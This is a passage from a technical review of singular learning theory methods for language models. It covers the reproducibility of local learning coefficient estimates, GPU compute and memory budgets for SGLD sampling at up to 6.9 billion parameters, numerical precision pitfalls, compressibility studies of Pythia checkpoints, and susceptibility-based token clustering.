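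*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll et al., 2025) largely avoids the problem by measuring only fully trained models. Its transformers learn regression from examples in their input, with training tasks drawn from a fixed set of $M$. For intermediate $M$, a transformer first approximates ridge regression, a general method that also works on new tasks, and later specializes in the $M$ tasks it has seen. To explain this, Carroll and colleagues needed the LLCs of both solutions. They estimated the general solution's LLC from models trained on many tasks, which end near ridge regression, and the specialized solution's LLC from models trained on few tasks. The specialized solution's estimate rose with $M$ and passed the general one's at about the smallest $M$ at which the general solution appears temporarily, as their explanation predicts. They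 note, however, that the solutions that influence a run partway through training may differ from those where other runs end.

Recent theory offers some reason to expect the LLC to matter late in training. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model late training as diffusion through a porous material. In their account, the distance the weights travel after $t$ steps grows as

$$t^{\,d_s/(2\lambda)},$$

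where $d_s$, the spectral dimension, describes how quickly training explores the region it can reach. If $\lambda = 10$ and $d_s = 5$, for example, doubling the distance takes 16 times as many steps. The relation holds near critical points. Hennick and De Baerdemacker argue that degenerate saddle points are common enough to keep late training close to one, but that early in training the gradient can dominate and the relation may fail. Their theory links the LLC to the path of training without defining it on a slope. The 2026 paper *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* also keeps the definition at local minima.

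### Is it reproducible?

The evidence for reproducibility is much better, at least in small models. Hoogland and colleagues trained their language model from five random seeds and found the first four stages in every run. In three of the runs, the fifth stage split into two. Lau and colleagues studied an image classifier, ResNet18, under different training settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum consistently gave lower estimates, along with better test accuracy. They had no exact values for this network, so they compared only runs that differed in one setting.

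A smooth curve is weaker evidence than agreement between training runs. Hoogland and colleagues reset the random seed before sampling each checkpoint, so all the chains receive the same noise and the same sequence of batches. This makes differences between checkpoints easier to see, but any error from the shared noise can repeat along the whole curve. The stage boundaries also depend on checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the use of a logarithmic time axis and the threshold for calling the curve flat.

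Reproducibility doesn't make the number an LLC. In the example with $b = 0.5$, a perfect sampler would return $-12.0$ every time.

### Do its changes mark real changes in the model?

An estimate can rise during training only because the checkpoint gets closer to a minimum. If $b$ shrinks from 0.5 to 0, the estimate rises by 12.5, even though the curvature and the LLC at the minimum stay the same. The rise equals $n\beta$ times the fall in the checkpoint's loss, because the loss of the sampled weights hardly changes. A curve that rises whenever the loss falls could therefore be mostly a rescaled loss curve, as the full-model estimates for Pythia-1B were.

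The stage figures for the 3-million-parameter transformer allow a rough check. The early version of the paper gives the change in loss for each stage, and the later version sets $n\beta$ to $100/\log 100$, or 21.7. If the early figures used the same setting, we can calculate the change in the sampled weights' average loss by dividing each change in the estimate by 21.7 and adding the change in the checkpoint's loss.

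| Stage | Change in checkpoint's loss | Change in estimate | Implied change in sampled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $-2.33$ | $+26.4$ | $-1.11$ |
| 2 | $-1.22$ | $+22.5$ | $-0.18$ |
| 3 | $-0.18$ | $-1.57$ | $-0.25$ |
| 4 | $-0.40$ | $+8.62$ | $0.00$ |
| 5 | $-0.34$ | $+1.77$ | $-0.26$ |

In the fourth stage, the rise in the estimate matches the fall in the checkpoint's loss almost exactly. The model may have gained structure that the sampler's noise destroys, which would be a real increase in complexity, or the chains from both checkpoints may have ended in similar places. The estimate alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. The third stage is more informative. The sampled weights improved by more than the checkpoint did, so the estimate fell, whereas it would have risen if it only mirrored the checkpoint's loss. But a steeper slope at the end of the stage could also have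 caused this fall.

The main evidence that these changes are real therefore comes from a separate study, in which Hoogland and colleagues matched most of the stages to changes in the model's behaviour and attention heads. This supports the boundaries in that model even if none of the individual estimates is a valid LLC, but a boundary in a larger model may have a different cause.

Recomputing the curve with the KL loss would help separate the explanations. A boundary that appears in both curves can't come only from a change in the slope of the training loss, because the KL divergence has no slope at any checkpoint. If the boundary appears only with the ordinary loss, the researcher should first compare it with the loss curve and the size of the gradient.

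## Compute, memory and ways to cut them

Repeating an LLC curve with a second loss function or a second cutoff doubles the compute, so the compute needed for a single curve largely determines how many of these checks a researcher can run. Pythia-6.9B is a useful example because it has 154 public checkpoints and is among the largest models that researchers have sampled.

### A compute budget for 6.9 billion parameters

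Running a model on one token takes about two arithmetic operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Computing the gradient takes about four more. For a model with $N$ weights, a run that uses $T_g$ tokens for gradient steps and $T_e$ tokens for evaluating the loss therefore needs about

$$6N\,T_g + 2N\,T_e$$

operations. Attention between positions adds roughly 4% for texts of 1,024 tokens, which the budget ignores.

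Suppose that the researcher samples all the weights with four chains of 500 steps, using 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step, and that each GPU performs 200 trillion operations a second. This speed requires 16-bit multiplication and is optimistic for an A100, whose theoretical peak is 312 trillion, but modest for newer GPUs.

| Task | Tokens | Operations | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling at one checkpoint | 65.5 million | $2.7 \times 10^{18}$ | 3.8 |
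| Sampling at 154 checkpoints | 10.1 billion | $4.2 \times 10^{20}$ | 580 |
| Evaluating a million probe tokens at each of 2,000 draws | 2 billion | $2.8 \times 10^{19}$ | 38 |
| Training the model, for comparison | 300 billion | $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ | 17,000 |

Estimating a complete LLC curve takes about 3.4% of the compute used to train the model. Tuning can take nearly as much again, because a search over 144 combinations of settings and checkpoints, with every run at full length, would take about 540 GPU-hours.

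Per-token susceptibilities take far more compute, because the covariance requires the loss on every probe token at every draw. Evaluating a million probe tokens takes ten times as much compute as the sampling. This assumes that every position in the probe text counts as a probe. Scoring only the last token of each 1,024-token text would take about a thousand times more compute for the same number of probes.

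Estimating susceptibilities also takes a separate sampling run for each component. Pythia-6.9B has 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP blocks. At 42 GPU-hours per run, a single checkpoint would take about 44,000 GPU-hours, or 2.6 times as many as training the model.

### Memory for the sampler

A sampler with RMSprop preconditioning keeps four numbers for every weight: its current value, its value at the checkpoint (the anchor), its gradient and the running average of its squared gradient. For a model with 6.9 billion weights, storing each of these in 32-bit precision takes 27.6 GB, so the total is about 110 GB. This is too much for an 80 GB A100 but fits on a 141 GB H200.

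Training with Adam also needs four sets, because Adam keeps a second running average but has no anchor. Timaeus found that sampling takes more memory than training. By this count, that is true only with an Adam-style sampler, which needs five sets, or 138 GB.

Activations and predictions also take memory. For one batch of 32 sequences, the scores for Pythia's 50,304 possible next tokens fill 6.6 GB in 32-bit precision, not counting the copies needed for the gradient. Processing a few sequences at a time and adding up their gradients avoids most of this. If the published checkpoint is in a 16-bit format, the researcher can also store the anchor in that format without loss, which saves 13.8 GB.

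Running the four chains at the same time multiplies most of these requirements by four. Running them one after another on the same GPU takes longer but needs no extra memory.

### When rounding removes the noise

Storing everything in 16 bits would halve the 110 GB, but the sampler's steps can be too small to change a 16-bit weight. The common format bfloat16 keeps about eight significant binary digits. Near 0.02, a typical size for a weight, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.000122 apart, so an update smaller than half that distance, 0.000061, rounds back to the old value.

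The noise in one SGLD step has standard deviation $\sqrt\eta$. At $\eta = 10^{-10}$ this is $10^{-5}$, so only a six-standard-deviation draw would move the weight. The chain would stay at the checkpoint, so the LLC estimate would be close to zero however many steps it ran. In 32-bit precision, neighbouring numbers near 0.02 are about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ apart, so the same noise has its full effect.

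Published step sizes are usually large enough that rounding does not erase updates to typical weights. For their scaling comparison, Kreer and colleagues used bfloat16 with $\eta = 5 \times 10^{-6}$, which gives the noise a standard deviation of 0.0022, or 18 times the spacing between bfloat16 values near 0.02. Updates to larger weights are more likely to be lost because the spacing grows with the size of the number. Just above 1, where many normalization weights lie, the spacing is 0.0078. With the smaller step size used for Pythia-2.8B, $8 \times 10^{-7}$, such a weight would move only about once in 80,000 steps. That run sampled only attention weights, but a chain over the full model with these settings would effectively freeze many normalization weights.

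Rounding can also remove the pull towards the checkpoint while leaving the noise. In the Pythia-2.8B run, $\gamma$ was 7,000, so a weight that has moved by 0.012 gets a pull of 0.000034 per step. If this pull is added to a bfloat16 weight near 0.02 in a separate operation, rounding leaves the weight unchanged. Without the pull to restrain the noise, the draws spread too far. Adding the gradient, pull and noise together in 32-bit precision before rounding mostly prevents this, because the noise makes the rounding random and the pull survives on average.

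It is safer to keep the sampled weights in 32-bit precision and make a temporary 16-bit copy for the multiplications. The copy takes another 13.8 GB if the program copies the whole model at once. Its rounding errors are harmless when the sampled weights have moved much farther than 0.000061 from the checkpoint.

Stochastic rounding is an alternative that uses fewer resources. It rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that keep the average correct. But it adds its own noise. At $\eta = 10^{-10}$, a weight near 0.02 would get about ten times the intended variance per step.

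The loss also needs 32-bit precision. Between 2 and 4, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.0156 apart, so rounding can change a loss by up to 0.0078. At $n\beta = 2{,}000$, an error that large in the checkpoint's loss would shift the LLC estimate by almost 16. The simplest test for all these problems is to run one short chain in each format with the same random numbers and compare the displacements and loss traces.

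### What published runs cost

Gordon and colleagues used up to 40 H200 GPUs at once for their susceptibility study, and every run finished within five days. They did not log exact GPU-hours, but these limits mean the Pythia-1.4B run took at most 4,800, an average of at most 12.5 for each of the model's 384 attention heads.

Gordon and colleagues' chain settings lead to a similar figure. Each head needed four chains of 100 draws, with 160 steps between draws and 16 sequences per step. If the sequences had 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 12 GPU-hours for sampling and 1 for evaluating the 780,000 probe tokens. Because they evaluated the probes only once every 160 steps, sampling accounts for most of this total, whereas evaluation accounts for most of the 6.9-billion-parameter budget.

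Evaluating the loss probably took most of the compute in the Gemma 2 9B reward-model study, for which Wang and colleagues report about 2,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's B200. They drew 400 samples and needed the loss on 74,508 training pairs and the benchmark examples for each sample. That makes about 63 million evaluations of a prompt with a response, compared with 384,000 for the gradient steps used in sampling. If each evaluation covers 1,000 tokens, the formula gives roughly 1,600 GPU-hours, of which sampling accounts for about 30.

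By the same count, the measurement took about 140 times as many operations as training the reward model, which was trained for only one epoch. Timaeus's rule that anyone who can train a model can also sample from it therefore applies to memory and software more than to total compute. For a fine-tuned model with a small training set, measuring influence across the whole set can take far more compute than the fine-tuning did.

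Kreer and colleagues compared the BIF with EK-FAC, the older influence method, on a machine with four A100s. They measured how 400 training sequences affected 18 queries in Pythia models of different sizes, with every sequence cut or padded to 150 tokens. For the largest models, the BIF was about 100 times faster and used the same peak GPU memory.

The difference arises because EK-FAC first has to fit an approximation to the curvature, for which the team used a million data points. For Pythia-2.8B, the fitted matrices filled 41 GiB on disk. EK-FAC can reuse them for later queries, whereas the BIF has to evaluate every training example and query at every draw.

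The BIF's speed advantage over EK-FAC depends on the number of examples. By the paper's formulas, the BIF's compute grows with the number of draws times the total number of examples, here $2{,}000 \times 418 = 836{,}000$. EK-FAC's compute grows with the amount of fitting data plus the number of pairs to score, here about 1,007,000. These totals are nearly equal, so much of the hundredfold difference must have other causes, likely the decomposition of large matrices, which takes compute proportional to the cube of layer width, and memory-saving options that moved some of the work to the CPU. With a million training sequences and the same 18 queries, the formulas give 2 billion for the BIF and 19 million for EK-FAC, so EK-FAC would probably be faster.

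For an image classifier with 2 million parameters, EK-FAC was about five times faster than the BIF. The BIF has a clearer advantage for influences between individual tokens, because one set of draws gives the whole token-by-token matrix, while a simple EK-FAC implementation needs memory proportional to the length of the text. The speed comparison does not cover accuracy, because retraining the larger Pythia models to check the predictions would have taken too much compute.

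### Sampling fewer weights

Weight restriction reduces memory use. An attention head in Pythia-6.9B has about 2.1 million weights, so storing four 32-bit numbers for each takes 34 MB. The other weights never change, so they can stay in 16-bit precision, and total memory before activations falls from 110 GB to about 14 GB.

The saving in compute is smaller. The whole model still has to run, but the program computes gradients only from the output back to the sampled layer. A gradient step therefore takes about four operations per weight for a head in the first layer and about two for one in the last, instead of six. Evaluating the probes can also take less compute, because the activations below the sampled layer are the same at every draw and the program can store them after computing them once. Averaged over all layers, this halves the compute for evaluation with no loss in accuracy. The stored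 activations take about 8 GB for a million tokens in 16-bit precision.

Restricting sampling to one component's weights is exact when the goal is that component's LLC or susceptibility. Using it in place of sampling the full model means assuming that changes in the other weights do not matter. Kreer and colleagues sampled only the attention weights, so their runs do not show how much the influences would change if the MLP weights moved as well. This could be tested with modest compute by repeating the measurement with all the weights of Pythia-14M.

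Choosing quantities that don't require restricted sampling also avoids a separate run for each component. Wang and colleagues used the reward model's losses on benchmark examples, so they could compute all their susceptibilities from one set of draws. However, these values don't show which component is responsible for a response.

Low-rank sampling would change a weight matrix only by adding the product of two thin matrices, as in the fine-tuning method LoRA, instead of moving every entry independently. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, this reduces the number of sampled values from 16.8 million to 65,536.

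But the two thin matrices add the scaling degeneracy of a deep linear network. For example, writing a single weight $u$ with loss $u^2$ as a product $ab$ leaves the LLC at 1/2, but raises the multiplicity from 1 to 2, and the pull towards the checkpoint now acts on $a$ and $b$ instead of $u$. Fixing one of the matrices avoids this degeneracy, but the weights can then move only in the directions that the fixed matrix allows. Deep linear networks would be a good first test.

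### Fewer draws and evaluations

Shortening the chains reduces compute proportionally, and it may be safer for an LLC estimate than the number of parameters suggests. With ideal sampling, the variance of $n\beta L_n(w)$ is at most about $\lambda$, the value being estimated. The relative error of an average over $M$ independent draws is therefore at most about $1/\sqrt{M\lambda}$. For one draw, this bound is about 13% when $\lambda = 60$ and about 1.3% when $\lambda = 6{,}000$. A model with a larger LLC can need fewer draws for the same relative precision, which may explain why Timaeus found that a few hundred were often enough.

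This argument doesn't help if the chain is too short to reach the shallow directions, because more precise averaging doesn't remove the resulting bias. It also doesn't apply to susceptibilities or BIFs, which depend on covariances. A correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.05 with 400 independent draws and 0.02 with 2,000, whatever the size of the model. Neighbouring draws in a chain are similar, so the real errors are larger.

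That similarity also makes it wasteful to evaluate the probes at every step. Evaluating them at every fifth step of the budgeted run would leave 400 draws, as many as in the Gordon and Gemma studies, and reduce the compute from 38 to about 8 GPU-hours. If the chain moves slowly, the loss in precision should be small. A researcher can test this by comparing the susceptibilities computed from all the draws with those computed from every fifth one.

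Every chain discards its burn-in steps, so running fewer, longer chains wastes less compute. With a burn-in of 100 steps, four chains of 500 steps discard 400 steps in total, whereas one chain of 2,000 steps discards 100. But with only one chain, you can't check whether separate runs agree.

### Fewer checkpoints and probe tokens

Measuring fewer checkpoints also reduces compute in proportion, but it can miss important changes that happen between them. One reasonable choice for Pythia is to keep all 21 checkpoints up to step 10,000, then every tenth one and the last. These 35 checkpoints would take about 130 GPU-hours instead of 580. The researcher could then measure more checkpoints wherever the curve bends, although a stage as brief as the small transformer's third may not show up as a bend.

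A smaller probe set works well for common patterns but can miss rare ones. Gordon and colleagues measured 780,000 tokens and found 510 clusters, including one of only 60 tokens, all dashes that separate parts of a sentence. A random tenth of the data would contain about six of these dashes, too few for the clustering method, which rejects groups of fewer than 20. Sampling more heavily from rare types of text would help, but only for patterns the researcher already expects.

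Influence studies involve the same choice. Kreer and colleagues contrast the BIF with TrackStar, a gradient-based method. TrackStar has covered 160 billion training tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model without subsampling, but its index takes up to 87 terabytes of storage.

### Splitting the model across GPUs

Sharding divides a model among several GPUs, which reduces the memory each GPU needs but not the total number of operations. With eight GPUs, the 110 GB become about 14 GB each, plus activations. Timaeus uses sharding but gives no measurements.

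In principle, sharding does not affect accuracy as long as each GPU generates the right noise. When several GPUs hold copies of the same weight, every copy must receive the same random number. If eight copies received independent noise and the program then averaged them, the noise variance would be one-eighth of the intended value. If GPUs holding different weights use the same random seed, weights that should move independently will move together. Ordinary training code adds no such noise, so running it doesn't reveal either mistake. Sampling a small model with and without sharding, and comparing the variances and correlations of the displacements, would expose both.

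### What DevInterp provides

Version 2.0 of *DevInterp* (Snell, Wind and colleagues, 2026), the open-source Python library from Timaeus, covers LLC estimates, susceptibilities and BIFs. It works with more than 85 types of model from the Hugging Face library and with TransformerLens, an interpretability package. Its introductory example computes the LLC and susceptibilities of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters.

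The library separates sampling from analysis. Its `sample` function runs the chains and saves the loss on every evaluated token at every draw. Other functions compute the LLC or BIF from the saved file, so a second analysis of the same draws needs no new GPU time. The researcher can also limit how many batches of each dataset the program evaluates per draw.

The saved losses for a million probe tokens and 2,000 draws take up 8 GB per component in 32-bit precision before compression, or 8.4 TB for all 1,056 components of Pythia-6.9B. If the researcher needs only the covariance with a single quantity, keeping running totals instead would take a few megabytes per component, but the losses from individual draws would no longer be available for other analyses.

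Researchers can restrict the weights with short codes that select a layer, an attention head, an MLP block or the embeddings. They can also supply a different loss function if it returns one value per token, so they should be able to use the KL divergence from the checkpoint's predictions. The standard interface expects a next-token prediction model and texts of equal length. To use a reward model's loss on pairs of answers, researchers would need the lower-level sampling function, which accepts custom evaluation code.

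The library's project page describes no options for sharding, numerical precision or low-rank sampling. Older documentation for Timaeus's *devinterp* package includes a helper function with a setting for DeepSpeed, a library that distributes models across GPUs, but this shows only that the function could prepare data for a DeepSpeed run. Anyone sampling a model too large for one GPU will therefore probably have to do their own checks of the distributed noise and the rounding.

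## Learning coefficients of models up to 6.9 billion parameters

Only two published studies appear to have estimated LLCs for language models above one billion parameters, and both used Pythia. *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, by researchers at Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute, is the larger one. It covers nine Pythia models, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints from much of their training. The team had no exact LLCs to check against, so it compared its estimates with a separate measurement of how far each model can be compressed before its predictions get much worse.

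### Why a low LLC should mean a short description

The argument starts from minimum description length, the principle that the best model of a dataset is the one that allows the shortest total message. Suppose you send $n$ examples to someone who has the same network architecture but not the weights. A two-part code first sends the weights, to some precision, and then the data, compressed using the network's predictions. More precise weights lengthen the first part and shorten the second.

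The team proves that some two-part code needs only

$$\lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n$$

more than a code built on the true distribution, up to a bounded term. To construct it, they choose a finite set of reference distributions, so that everything the network can express lies within a KL divergence $\epsilon$ of one of them. Each reference distribution gets a code word of length $\log(V_{\text{total}}/V(\epsilon))$, where $V(\epsilon)$ is the volume of weight settings that come within $\epsilon$ of it. Distributions that many weight settings can produce therefore get short code words. Since $V(\epsilon)$ shrinks as $\epsilon^\lambda$, the length grows as $\lambda\log(1/\epsilon)$. The best tolerance is proportional to $1/n$, because $n$ examples can't distinguish finer differences, and this gives $\lambda\log n$.

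With a million examples, a solution with an LLC of 100 takes about 2,000 bits to describe, and one with an LLC of 200 takes about 4,000. The proof assumes that the examples are independent and that some weight setting reproduces the true distribution exactly. Neither assumption holds for text, though the team argues that treating each 2,048-token window as one example is reasonable for pretraining.

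The step from this theorem to ordinary compression is informal. If a computer rounds each of $d$ weights to a grid with spacing $h$, all the settings that round to the same point fill a cell with a volume of about $h^d$. Requiring this cell to be no larger than the volume of good settings gives the number of bits needed per weight:

$$b^* \approx \frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon}.$$

But a cell of the right volume can still stick out of the region of good settings if that region is long and thin. The formula also drops the constant in the volume law, which matters at the team's tolerance of 0.5 nats. The logarithm equals 1 at that tolerance, so the formula gives only half a bit per weight even for a regular model, with $\lambda = d/2$, while the coarsest grid in the experiment uses two bits. The formula gives a reason to expect compressibility to fall as the LLC rises, but it doesn't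 predict the slope.

### Compressing the Pythia models

The checkpoints run from step 2,000 to step 90,000, or from 4.2 to 189 billion tokens. The team left out later ones because the original training runs looked unstable. The 12 checkpoints before step 2,000 are also missing, so the study provides little evidence about early development.

The main test was quantization, which stores each weight as one of a few allowed values. The program moves any weight outside the range from $-m$ to $m$ to the nearest end and rounds the rest to evenly spaced values. With $m = 0.06$ and a setting of $n_q = 8$, for example, the allowed values are 0.02 apart, so a weight of 0.033 becomes 0.04 and one of 0.09 becomes 0.06. For each $n_q$, the team searched for the $m$ that gave the lowest loss. The critical $n_q$ is the smallest that keeps the increase in loss within 0.5 nats, so a high value means the model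 is hard to compress. The team chose 0.5 because the loss curves bend there, and other thresholds gave curves of similar shape.

The team also tried several other ways of damaging or compressing the models.

| Method | Relation to the LLC estimate |
|---|---|
| Quantization with the best range | Critical $n_q$ rises linearly over part of training ($R^2$ of 0.98 or more at every size) |
| Quantization with the range set by the largest weight | Critical $n_q$ rises, but the linear fits are worse |
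| Factorization: replacing some weight matrices with products of thinner ones | Models mostly become harder to compress as the estimate rises, but Pythia-6.9B levels off late in training |
| Noise proportional to each weight | Models mostly tolerate less noise as the estimate rises |
| Noise of the same size for every weight | No simple relation |
| Pruning: removing random attention heads, then retraining for 1,000 steps | Loss curves too irregular to compare |

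The high $R^2$ values apply only to selected ranges of checkpoints, because the team left some points out of each fit. Quantization failed altogether at step 90,000 for the 14-million and 70-million parameter models. It is also unclear which quantity is linear. The formula predicts that the number of bits, $\log_2 n_q$, is linear, and the paper's introduction describes the result this way, but its results section describes $n_q$ itself as linear. The two would be hard to distinguish over a narrow range.

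Factorization is a weaker test for the smallest and largest models. Most of a small model's weights are in the embedding matrices, which this method does not factorize, so it barely compresses the model. For Pythia-6.9B late in training, the loss curve bends where the loss has increased by 1 to 1.5 nats, so a threshold of 0.5 nats may be too low.

The results for Pythia-2.8B need extra care because of the faulty checkpoint files. The LLC curve rises smoothly for every model above 70 million parameters, so the team can't have loaded the files that contain the same weights at every step. They could still have loaded copies of the deduplicated model.

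### How far the chains got

Every estimate used preconditioned SGLD on full 2,048-token texts from the Pile, with $n\beta = 30$, $\gamma = 300$, a batch size of 32 and four chains. One estimate for Pythia-6.9B took about 3.5 hours on an H200, so measuring all 154 checkpoints would take about 540 GPU-hours.

Sampling used smaller steps and shorter chains for the larger models. The last column of the next table shows the fraction of its long-run variance that a chain would reach along a flat direction if the sampler were plain SGLD with the listed step size.

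| Pythia model | Step size | Steps per chain | Share of final variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | $10^{-3}$ | 200 | 100% |
| 31M, 70M | $3 \times 10^{-4}$ | 200 | 100% |
| 160M, 410M | $10^{-4}$ | 200 | over 99% |
| 1B, 1.4B | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 100 | 59% |
| 2.8B | $10^{-5}$ | 100 | 26% |
| 6.9B | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 100 | 9% |

Preconditioning changes these numbers. If it made every step ten times larger, as the settings of the Gemma reward-model run imply, Pythia-6.9B would reach 59%. But the chains for the largest models probably still would not have had time to settle, while those for the small models would. According to *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), SGLD-based estimators need many passes through the data to settle. The four chains on Pythia-6.9B used 12,800 texts in total, a tiny fraction of Pythia's training data.

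Differences between model sizes therefore partly reflect the sampler. The team avoided this problem by comparing only checkpoints of the same model, measured with the same settings.

### Are the values plausible?

The estimates are on the order of hundreds for every model, although the parameter counts differ by a factor of about 500. For Pythia-6.9B, the upper bound on the LLC is 3.45 billion. One would expect a very degenerate model to have an LLC far below this, but a value in the hundreds is hard to believe. With an LLC of 300, the leading term of the description length at step 90,000 would be about 7,900 bits, or one kilobyte, and Pythia-6.9B has memorized far more text than that. The theorem's bounded term could explain part of the difference, but the team lists these values as unrealistic.

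Much smaller networks can give similar estimates. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports an SGLD estimate of 116.7 ± 2.2 for a small network that had grokked, meaning it generalized long after it had fitted its training data. The estimate was 157 ± 57 with settings carried over from another version of the network.

The estimates are also large enough to raise doubts about the draws. At $n\beta = 30$, an estimate of 100 means that the sampled models' loss is on average 3.3 nats above the checkpoint's. An estimate of 300 means 10 nats, which would make the sampled models worse than uniform guessing (a loss of 10.8). If noise has completely scrambled the sampled models, as it nearly did in Ji and colleagues' full-model runs on Pythia-1B, the estimate is about $30 \times (10.8 - L)$, where $L$ is the checkpoint's loss. That gives 234 for a loss of 3.0 and 258 for 2.2.

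This would explain why the estimates are in the hundreds at every size and why they rise smoothly as the loss falls. However, the calculation assumes that the code averages the loss over tokens, as the paper's definition does. If the code instead summed the loss over each 2,048-token text, an estimate of 300 would mean an excess loss of only 0.005 nats per token, and the draws would be very close to the checkpoint. The average loss of the draws, which the sampler already computes, would show whether the code averages or sums.

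Varying the temperature would be another test, since the $n\beta$ of 30 is far below the value that theory recommends. Chen and Murfet (2025) prove in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* that the temperature acts as a resolution setting, so a low $n\beta$ reveals only coarse features of the loss landscape.

In theory, the average loss of the draws plotted against $1/(n\beta)$ forms a straight line with slope $\lambda$. Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026) point out in *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* that the line can bend with finite data, especially for deep models, and the estimate then depends on the temperatures chosen. They fit a parabola to reduce this dependence. If the Pythia draws are scrambled networks, their loss will hardly change with temperature, so doubling $n\beta$ will roughly double the estimate.

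### Other explanations for the correlation

Training time alone could produce most of the correlation. Within each model, the LLC estimate and the critical $n_q$ both rise as training goes on, and the team's plots of critical $n_q$ against training step look much like its plots against the LLC. Two unrelated quantities that grow smoothly can fit a straight line very well when plotted against each other. For example, a linear fit between $\log t$ and $t^{1/4}$ has an $R^2$ of 0.985 over steps 2,000 to 90,000 if the checkpoints are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Ouyang and colleagues, whom *Compressibility Measures Complexity* cites, also linked compressibility to training time, finding that quantization to a few bits works better on undertrained models.

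Both the LLC estimate and the quantization test subtract the checkpoint's loss from the loss of an altered model, and the checkpoint's loss is closely tied to training time. If the models drawn for the LLC estimate are scrambled, the study shows only that models with lower loss are harder to quantize.

Ordinary curvature could also produce the correlation, with no need for degeneracy. Rounding to a grid with spacing $\Delta$ moves each weight by a roughly random amount with variance $\Delta^2/12$. If the loss is quadratic with Hessian $H$, it rises by about $\Delta^2\operatorname{tr}H/24$. Setting this equal to the tolerance $\epsilon$ gives

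$$n_q^* \approx m\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{tr}H}{6\epsilon}}.$$

With perfect sampling at $n\beta = 30$ and $\gamma = 300$, a direction with curvature $\mu$ well below 10 adds about $\mu/20$ to the LLC estimate, so steeper curvature in these directions raises both numbers. In the paper's theory, curvature is a minor correction. This is right for very small tolerances, but 0.5 nats is not small. The study did not test whether the Hessian trace predicts compressibility as well as the LLC estimate does.

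Weight growth is a less likely explanation. If every weight doubled while the network's sensitivity to percentage changes stayed the same, the critical $n_q$ would not change, because the best range would double too. Noise of a fixed size would do less damage, so the LLC estimate would fall. Weight growth would therefore weaken the correlation rather than create it. The team suspects this growth also explains why noise of the same size for every weight showed no simple relation to the LLC.

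The correlation therefore shows that the estimates are orderly and point in the expected direction. But the paper presents it as an independent check that the sampler captures meaningful information about complexity. To support this claim, the LLC would have to predict compressibility better than training step, loss or curvature does. A first test could correlate changes in the LLC with changes in compressibility between neighbouring checkpoints, which removes the shared trend. A better test would compare the standard and deduplicated versions of a Pythia model at the same step. If their LLC estimates differ, the version with the higher estimate should also be harder to quantize.

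### Other measurements above one billion parameters

This table lists the published LLC estimates for language models with at least one billion parameters.

| Model | Study | Checkpoints | All weights sampled? | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, 1.4B | *Compressibility Measures Complexity* | From steps 2,000 to 90,000 | Yes | Estimate rises smoothly and tracks quantization |
| Pythia-2.8B | *Compressibility Measures Complexity* | From steps 2,000 to 90,000 | Yes | Same, but the training data are uncertain |
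| Pythia-6.9B | *Compressibility Measures Complexity* | From steps 2,000 to 90,000 | Yes | Same for quantization; factorization levels off late |
| Pythia-1B | Ji and colleagues | All 154 | Yes, and also one component or layer at a time | Full-model estimate mirrors the loss |

Ji and colleagues, at the University of California, Los Angeles, are the only group here from outside the circle of researchers who developed the method. There seem to be no published LLC estimates for OLMo, Llama, Qwen or Gemma models of this size. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma reward model is larger than any model in the table, but Wang and colleagues measured its susceptibilities, not its LLC.

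All four rows come from models with similar architectures, trained on the Pile in the same order, so a peculiarity of Pythia could affect every result. OLMo 2 is the obvious next family to test because it was trained on different data.

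## Susceptibilities and influence in models up to 9 billion parameters

Susceptibilities and BIFs are both covariances, and researchers can use them even when nobody knows the model's LLC.

### What a covariance avoids and what it adds

Unlike an LLC estimate, which needs the checkpoint's loss as an accurate baseline, a covariance needs no baseline. For example, if three draws have losses of 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4 on one token and 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 on another, the covariance is 0.02, and adding 5 to every loss does not change it.

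Errors of scale are also less harmful. If the draws spread 10% too far in every direction, the leading part of every covariance grows by 21%, but the ranking of the training examples, which is often all the researcher needs, stays the same. Researchers can also test predictions based on covariances by changing the data and retraining.

The drawback is sampling noise. If the preconditioned step size in the Gemma reward-model study was about $10^{-6}$, as its settings suggest, its 400 draws were equivalent to roughly 250 independent ones. In that case, the estimate of a true correlation of zero would have a standard error of about 0.06, and about 200 of the study's 74,508 training examples would show correlations beyond $\pm 0.19$ by chance.

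Every example uses the same draws, so averaging over many examples removes less of this noise than it would if each example had its own draws. If a few draws happen to have a high loss on both the benchmark and refusals, all the training examples with refusals will appear related to the benchmark. Detecting this coincidence would require running new chains.

Another difficulty is that random changes to the weights tend to damage the whole model, so most losses rise together. In Pythia-14M, Gordon and colleagues found that a single pattern of response across components accounted for 71% of the variance in the susceptibilities. Because this pattern would hide the differences between tokens, they subtracted each token's average over the components before comparing tokens.

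### Token clusters from 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters

Gordon and colleagues took 60,000 tokens in context from each of 13 parts of the Pile. For Pythia-14M, each token has a list of 32 susceptibilities, one per component. They linked every token to the 45 tokens with the most similar lists and looked for groups with low conductance, which is the share of a group's link weight that leads outside it. If a group's links have a total weight of 1,000 and 300 of that leads to tokens outside the group, the conductance is 0.3. A small random group has a conductance close to 1 because nearly all of its members' neighbours lie outside it.

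The search found 510 clusters. Some separate different uses of the same token, such as asterisks that mean multiplication and asterisks that mark emphasis in Markdown. Others combine different tokens with the same role, such as the variable names h, u and y after a multiplication sign. In most of the 30 randomly chosen clusters that the team examined, a single theme described more than 90% of the tokens.

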